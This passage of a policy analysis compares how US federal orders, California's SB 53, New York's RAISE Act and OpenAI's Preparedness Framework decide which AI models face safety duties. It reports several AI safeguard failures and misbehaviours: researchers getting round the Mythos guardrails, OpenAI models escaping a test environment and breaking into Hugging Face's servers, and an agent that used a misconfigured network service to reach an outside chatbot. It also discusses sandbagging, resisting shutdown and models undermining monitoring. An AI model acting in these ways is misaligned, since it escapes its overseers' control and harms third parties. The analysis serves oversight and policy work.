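Ten days after the signing, and well before the threshold was due, the government restricted two models through export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that the company needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Fable was a limited version of Mythos that the company had released widely that week. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping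 US Order* (2026).

According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarised, another US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safety guardrails. This would let users reach the models' unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports Anthropic's view that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too.

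If the reports are right, the trigger was a failure of safeguards around a capability that Anthropic already knew about. This supports the Biden order's rule that a model which meets the definition is still covered when it has safeguards. A regulator that judged Fable harmless because of its guardrails would have had to reverse itself within days of release. Trump's order provides for tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" but does not specify whether testers should switch the safeguards off first. For a pair such as Mythos and Fable, that could determine whether one or both models are covered.

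The department based the directive on export-control law, relying on a provision about emerging technologies essential to national security and another about the risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considered the use of both novel. The department had long advised companies that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada soon sued, arguing partly that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Just Security noted that such private letters are fairly routine for shipments of chips to China, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

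On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the more powerful model. This restored access for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the limited version, so the licence requirement for that model stayed in place.

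The case shows that the US government will act against a model because of one named danger, but it is weaker evidence of whether officials choose the right models. The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. That suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had published a threshold and applied it to every developer. Mayer Brown suggested a similar approach, in which the bureau could identify the technical parameters that cause concern and publish a control based on them.

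### The framework since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the unknowns.

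The public knows the framework's contents through people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if its developer keeps it closed, its abilities are state-of-the-art and it poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If these accounts are accurate, the definition has moved some way from the order's, which depends on cyber capability alone, and now also requires a model to be near the frontier, much as the EU test does. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out. The definition might then exclude a model that lags in general ability but is unusually good at hacking, which is the kind of model a hazard-specific scope test is supposed to catch.

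The exclusion of open models is harder to reconcile with a test based on danger. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. A downloadable model with the same cyber skills as a closed one is at least as dangerous, since its users can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies. Biden's definition referred to easy modification, which favors including open models. The reason for the exclusion may be that officials can do little about a model once its developer has published it, but a review before release would still give them time to act. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, noted that the exemption leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

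The reported review involves more than the text of the order suggests. Developers should hand over a model as close to release as possible. For up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would also restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally, which most AI rules do not cover.

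As talks continued, company leaders and the heads of the administration's AI task force set deadlines on 3 December for four central goals of a nonbinding accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Executive Order 14409 does not provide for external auditors, and it is unclear how the accord relates to the August framework.

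### The argument that the framework is a licence

Conner argues that these steps together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it to the public. His main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI announced a preview of the model limited to a small group of trusted partners. The company said the government had requested the restriction, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it bad news, because OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen the government force a competitor's models offline.

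Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares this reading. He described the arrangement to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Conner considers the Biden order's demands on AI and cloud companies small by comparison. Their agreement carries some weight because they otherwise differ about regulation.

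The evidence is good for June and July 2026 but thinner for the framework itself. The directive to Anthropic used export-control law, the request to OpenAI preceded the framework by more than a month, and both were made when no agreed process existed. OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that Congress has not authorised such a system and that neither companies nor courts can check a secret standard.

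Still, a company that considers refusing the 30-day review has to take the June directive into account. Participation is voluntary under the order, but the government has shown that it can halt a model by other means and has not explained when it will do so. On the public evidence, the review is better described as voluntary but backed by an implicit threat than as a "voluntary framework" or a "licence".

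### Biden's order and Trump's compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in the definition | CBRN weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control, as examples | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Where the line is | In the public text, with compute figures until officials defined technical conditions | In a classified threshold |
| Who can move it | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the NSA |
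| What decides in practice | Training compute | Government testing, if the developer takes part |
| What the developer does | Must report on training, security and test results | May give access for up to 30 days |
| Power to stop a release | None | None in the order itself |

The 2026 order is easier to carry out because it has only one danger to test for. The NSA has long experience of cyberattack, and testers can safely check whether a model has broken into a system. But under the order's wording, a model that could guide a novice in making a biological weapon is not covered if it is mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service saw a wider shift from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump. The "national security risks" in the unpublished framework may bring biological weapons back into scope, but only the government and the companies it has briefed would know.

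A developer could work out from its own training plans whether it would have to report under the 2023 order, but under the 2026 order it has to ask the government, because it cannot run a classified benchmark itself. Secrecy keeps developers from training a model to score just under the threshold, and keeps attackers from learning which skills the government fears most. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two similar models alike.

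Biden's order imposed a compulsory duty on developers but used compute, an indirect measure of danger, to decide which developers it applied to. Trump's order provides for testing the danger directly, but the test triggers no duty, and developers can decline to take part. A wrong result from the NSA's benchmark has therefore had limited legal consequences so far. If Congress attached binding duties to the same threshold, developers would have reason to contest the results, but the order gives them no right to do so.

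## A compute line with named catastrophic harms in California and New York

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI name much the same dangers as Biden's order, but they use training compute, rather than dangerous capabilities, to decide which models they cover. Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the figure Biden's order used for reporting. A developer has more extensive duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The named dangers then determine what a covered company has to assess and publish.

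The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A large frontier developer also exceeds the revenue threshold. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material changes.

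Every frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a short report covering details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer, a category that depends on revenue, has to publish a framework for managing that risk and summarise its assessments. A start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would therefore have to publish the short report, but would not have to assess whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

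### The case for using size to decide coverage

The main advantage of this design is certainty. A company can work out before a training run whether the law will apply, and no official has to classify the model. California's compute line has no exceptions, unlike the EU's presumption.

For any future change to SB 53's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell early that the law covers it, how easily this can be determined, and whether outsiders can verify it. A scope test based on specific hazards does badly on all three criteria, because it needs a finished model, specialist testers and, for any outside check, access to the model.

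The second advantage is that a covered company in California can focus its specialists on a short list of severe harms, whereas a company that has signed the EU's Code begins with a broad search that includes privacy and the concentration of power.

Supporters also argue that the law should produce evidence before it prescribes safeguards. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, warns that acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can then check their claims. As with the EU test, nobody has to prove a danger before the law applies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, so the report is partly a defence of his own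 work. But *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a similar view. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The compute line makes it certain which models the law covers, but officials cannot extend the law to a dangerous model below the line. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

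### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer will materially contribute to a disaster by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The disaster must meet a size threshold, arise from a single incident and involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct.

The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or if property damage or loss exceeds $1 billion. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. A cyberattack that cost its victim $300 million in repairs and cut its market value by $2 billion would therefore fall below the $1 billion threshold.

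The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model for 10,000 unconnected frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no one incident would come near the threshold.

The model must also do one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
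- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyber route covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. It does not cover an attack that a criminal directs personally after using a model to find software flaws, even if the attack causes billions of dollars in damage. Yet a model such as Claude Mythos Preview is dangerous partly because it saves human attackers time. Trump's order and the EU's Code both refer to cyber capabilities without requiring the model to act alone. The California list also leaves out the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, one of the four risks that the EU's Code specifies.

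"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. The statute does not define how large a contribution must be to count as material. If a model saved a weapon-maker two months of laboratory work on a two-year project, lawyers could disagree about whether its contribution was material.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer is not responsible for a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but it cannot excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines facts from fifty public papers into one working plan, because the plan itself may not be public. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and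 Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, treats this ability to combine information and guide a user as the difference between a frontier model and a search engine. This suggests that the exclusion would not cover such a plan.

The second exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government, and the third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

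### Thresholds that each company sets for itself

SB 53 comes closest to a capability trigger in its rules on the framework that large frontier developers must publish. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how it applies safeguards based on the results, how it reviews the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it involves third parties. Each company sets the level of these escalation thresholds itself. Several developers had already written such thresholds voluntarily.

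Under SB 53, a company that does not comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty. It may still change the framework, including by raising a threshold it finds inconvenient, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53's penalty for broken promises gives companies a reason to write vague ones, and the law does not set a minimum standard that would counter this. A company can plainly break a promise to withhold a model once it scores above 60% on a named virology test, but a promise to take "appropriate measures" at "elevated levels of capability" is much harder to break. The law also does not let anyone block a release because a model has crossed a threshold.

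The framework must also cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including risks from models that circumvent oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of these risks. The EU's duty to notify also begins before release, but it concerns a model's classification rather than the company's assessment of the danger.

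### Incident reports and penalties

Frontier developers of either size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The term covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
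- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue line, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover. The penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face it.

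SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Since companies do most of the testing themselves, these employees may be the only people who know that a published assessment is wrong.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

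Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut it down. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required independent audits and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat offences. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California's SB 53*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

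Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because he considered size a poor measure of danger. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. That decision is easier to reconcile with his second objection to SB 1047 than with his first. SB 53 is a disclosure law with lighter duties, so it burdens the developer of a large but harmless model much less than SB 1047 would have. But it still leaves out small, dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have.

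After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. It advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. SB 53's exclusion for public information follows the same reasoning. The group also warned against relying on a single threshold and recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric altogether. In July 2025, Wiener expanded SB 53, which was already before the legislature, into a transparency bill based on the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

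The July version separately defined "dangerous capability". According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the term meant the capacity to give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, to conduct or assist in a cyberattack, to commit certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, or to evade control. In that version, a catastrophic risk had to involve one of these capabilities. But the definition did not affect who was covered, because a "large developer" was anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

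In September, legislators moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk. They widened the definition by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but most of their other changes narrowed it. "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" became a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" no longer counted. The law now has no separate definition of dangerous capability, so a legislature that wanted the law's scope to depend on specific hazards would have to write one again.

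Another September amendment is more relevant to Newsom's first objection. Under the July version, a company that had trained one model above the compute line had duties for all its foundation models, including smaller ones, though it could exclude those without material catastrophic risk if it explained why in its safety protocol. The final law applies only to models above the line, so it does not cover a large developer's small, specialised biology model, which the July version could have covered.

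The same round of amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer". The Attorney General could have used that power to introduce thresholds based on capabilities. Instead, the Department of Technology now makes annual recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee described the changes as a response to the bill's opponents, so the changes are better evidence of what could pass than of how legislators thought it best to define danger.

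### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a law closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and the developer could have foreseen and prevented it.

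The act also banned large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A named danger would have determined whether a company could release a model, not just what it had to publish. The ban would have worked as a legal escalation threshold with no measurable level. A developer would have had to decide before release what "unreasonable" meant, and would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million if a court disagreed. This approach gives up much of the certainty of a compute line in exchange for the power to block the most dangerous models.

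The act's original scope test was also based on compute, but it included smaller models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The act described distillation as a way to produce a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The addition therefore covered models that could match a frontier model's capabilities but fall below the compute threshold. This was the closest that either state came to a scope test based on capability, although it concerned parity with a larger model rather than danger.

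Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's, and legislators won back some additions. She signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article. They adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and removed both the ban and the rule on distilled models.

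| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or a distilled model costing over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
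| Scale of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Ban on release | None | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It still differs from SB 53 in ways that could matter in practice. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, a power that California's agencies lack. However, New York has no special protection for employees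 who report dangers, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but a dangerous capability alone does not make it unlawful to run one there.

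Illinois has since enacted a frontier law as well. AEI describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets (Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). Escaping a developer's control and breaking into another company's systems are both dangers that SB 53 names, but California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

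The statute's wording makes this understandable. A developer has to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk only if the harm is enormous. Deception of the developer counts only if there is evidence that it materially increases catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft might have led to a different answer, because it also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". The original RAISE Act went further and required a report when a model acted on its own other than at a user's request, or when technical controls failed critically, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An escape followed by a successful break-in would probably have qualified. New York's amended act defines a critical safety incident the same way as California's, so it would not have changed the result.

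Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. The difference comes from what the duties require rather than from the scope tests. California's short list of catastrophes keeps companies focused, but because the reporting duty depends on nearly the same list, officials may not hear about a near miss that would show a catastrophe had become more likely. This is a serious defect because the law's main purpose is to gather evidence.

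In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

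The suit is unlikely to be based on a failure to report under SB 53, given the state's view of the reporting threshold. The law would allow a claim that a company broke its own framework, and it does not limit the state's remedies under other laws. The suit shows that California can act against a developer after an incident, but it does not yet show that SB 53's own penalties work.

Two days later, the state published recommendations for a stricter system. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline safety standards, that companies undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and that officials be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. If legislators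 adopt the cap, it could be California's first limit on a model triggered directly by a particular capability. Newsom has already signed two related bills, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other on a state register of AI auditors.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, according to Cooley. Both state laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. Trump's June order did not change this, because its review of models is voluntary and imposes no competing duty on developers. In November, California was still planning to extend its rules, and Newsom cited the lack of federal oversight as a reason.

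A federal law might also change California's scope test without displacing it. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must align them with any in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress defined covered models by their dangerous capabilities, the department would have to consider recommending the same for California, even though its other criteria favour a measure developers can calculate before training.

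## Separate thresholds for each danger in developers' own frameworks

California now requires large developers to publish thresholds of a kind that companies first adopted voluntarily, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. The companies' frameworks use named dangers almost entirely to set the points at which stricter measures apply.

Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called such promises "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development until they are ready. To write one, a company names a danger, describes the capability that would create it, tests for that capability and ties safeguards to the result. For biological weapons, a company might measure how far novices get towards making a known pathogen with the model's help. If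 they got far enough, the company would sell the model only with filters that block requests for such help, and would protect the model's weights against theft.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended the same approach under the name "responsible capability scaling". Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations for each, and be prepared to pause if the mitigations were not in place.

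This design lets people who disagree about what models will be able to do agree on a rule. Someone who doubts that models will ever help a novice make a pathogen can accept an expensive duty that begins only if one does. Companies can also match safeguards to each danger. A filter on biology questions may help stop a customer from getting a recipe for a toxin, but keeping a model from breaking out of a test environment takes different safeguards, such as cutting off its internet access during training. But such a commitment binds a company only if outsiders can tell when the model has reached the threshold and what the company then has to do.

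### How OpenAI chooses the dangers it tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 document, concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster just above SB 53's line of 50 people or $1 billion would be much smaller than the disasters OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent, although the company has other safeguards for lesser harms.

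OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale just described.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, the same people could not bring about the outcome at that scale or cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
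5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Under the second criterion, a danger that is plausible, severe and new still does not qualify if nobody knows how to test for it. This is sensible for an escalation threshold, which is useless without a measurement, but it means the list partly reflects which dangers can currently be tested for. The fifth criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly enough for society to correct it.

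Three tracked categories met the criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI put five other capabilities into "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical levels for them:

- Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
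- Sandbagging: performing differently in tests than in real use, which makes the tests misleading.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- Undermining safeguards: deceiving overseers, for example, or planting weaknesses in safety software.
- Nuclear and radiological: helping someone create such a threat without detection.

The first four all concern loss of control, which Biden's order and the EU's Code list alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI mostly applies them through its tracked categories. For example, if a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to account for that ability when it argues that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI says it treats nuclear weapons separately because the relevant information is classified and it has to work with the US government.

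Large-scale manipulation, one of the EU Code's four specified risks, is on neither list. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework but dropped the category in 2025, as Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI's framework also has a scope test, which depends largely on general capability. According to the passages Stein-Perlman quoted, the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only staff use it. The EU's rules have the same structure.

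### What High and Critical mean

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, and the second keeps only the top two. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the change. He wrote that the lower levels had little practical effect but had helped readers compare models.

High means that a model significantly expands an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a qualitatively new one. In the cybersecurity row below, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its operators have deliberately strengthened.

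| Danger | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
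| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or brings a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could use hacking skills to attack the systems that monitor it. OpenAI gives this as a reason for the extra requirement in the cybersecurity row, because a model that bypassed monitoring could prevent the company from managing every other risk.

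At the Critical level, the requirement is the same for all three dangers. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, the company had defined the Critical thresholds but not the safeguards that crossing them would require. A halt is a cautious default, but it postpones the most difficult decision until the company has a valuable model waiting for release.

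Stein-Perlman's criticisms mostly concern the High level. He could not tell whether the biological threshold means helping 0.01% of novices with the relevant background or all of them. He considered the cybersecurity threshold vague, and pointed out that a model might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. (SB 53's cyber route has a similar gap.) He also objected that safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, with no indication of how sure the company must be that they do.

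Both difficulties arose with Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability and began to monitor all use of the model with tools (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Many training and testing jobs stayed on hold until engineers moved them to more secure systems, while others that met the new requirements went ahead. The company restarted a large training run for future versions of the model on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

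OpenAI therefore halted only part of Astra's development. The table of thresholds does not settle two questions that determine whether this followed the 2025 wording. The first is whether the August requirements amount to the missing Critical standard. The second is whether the required halt applies as soon as OpenAI suspects that a model is Critical or only after it confirms this.

In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses automatic filters and monitors high-risk accounts more closely, and at first it let only a small group of testers use Astra's advanced cyber functions. These safeguards may well be adequate, but OpenAI does not state what level of assurance "sufficiently minimize" requires. Outsiders therefore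 cannot tell why a 91.5% refusal rate was enough in combination with the other safeguards, or whether 80% would have been.

### OpenAI's additions since 2025

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the law. It covers frontier models as California defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk as the EU defines them. Its term "systemic risks" includes both the catastrophic risks of SB 53 and the systemic risks of the AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The company's own thresholds remain in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in its announcement as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

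In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), one reason was that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. Another was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The model mainly responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, escaped during a cybersecurity test. The 2025 framework ties most of its High safeguards to release or to large-scale internal use, so a model still being tested mainly had security controls around it. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools.

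OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage of development instead of by danger. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). There are three stages, and a model must pass a safety review, which assesses both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next:

- Research: OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet and monitors all its output. A central control can stop that output within 35 seconds of an order.
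- Internal deployment: staff use the model for real work, where it may reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it.
- External deployment: the public gets access. OpenAI runs more safety tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and investigates misuse after release.

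This scheme still includes safeguards against specific dangers. For example, OpenAI adds filters to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons before staff can use a model outside isolation. But isolation and monitoring apply to every frontier model, whether or not it has reached a particular level.

An incident on 20 September supports this choice, because isolation that applied only to hacking exercises would not have covered the agent involved. The agent was training on a search task when it found a misconfigured network service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

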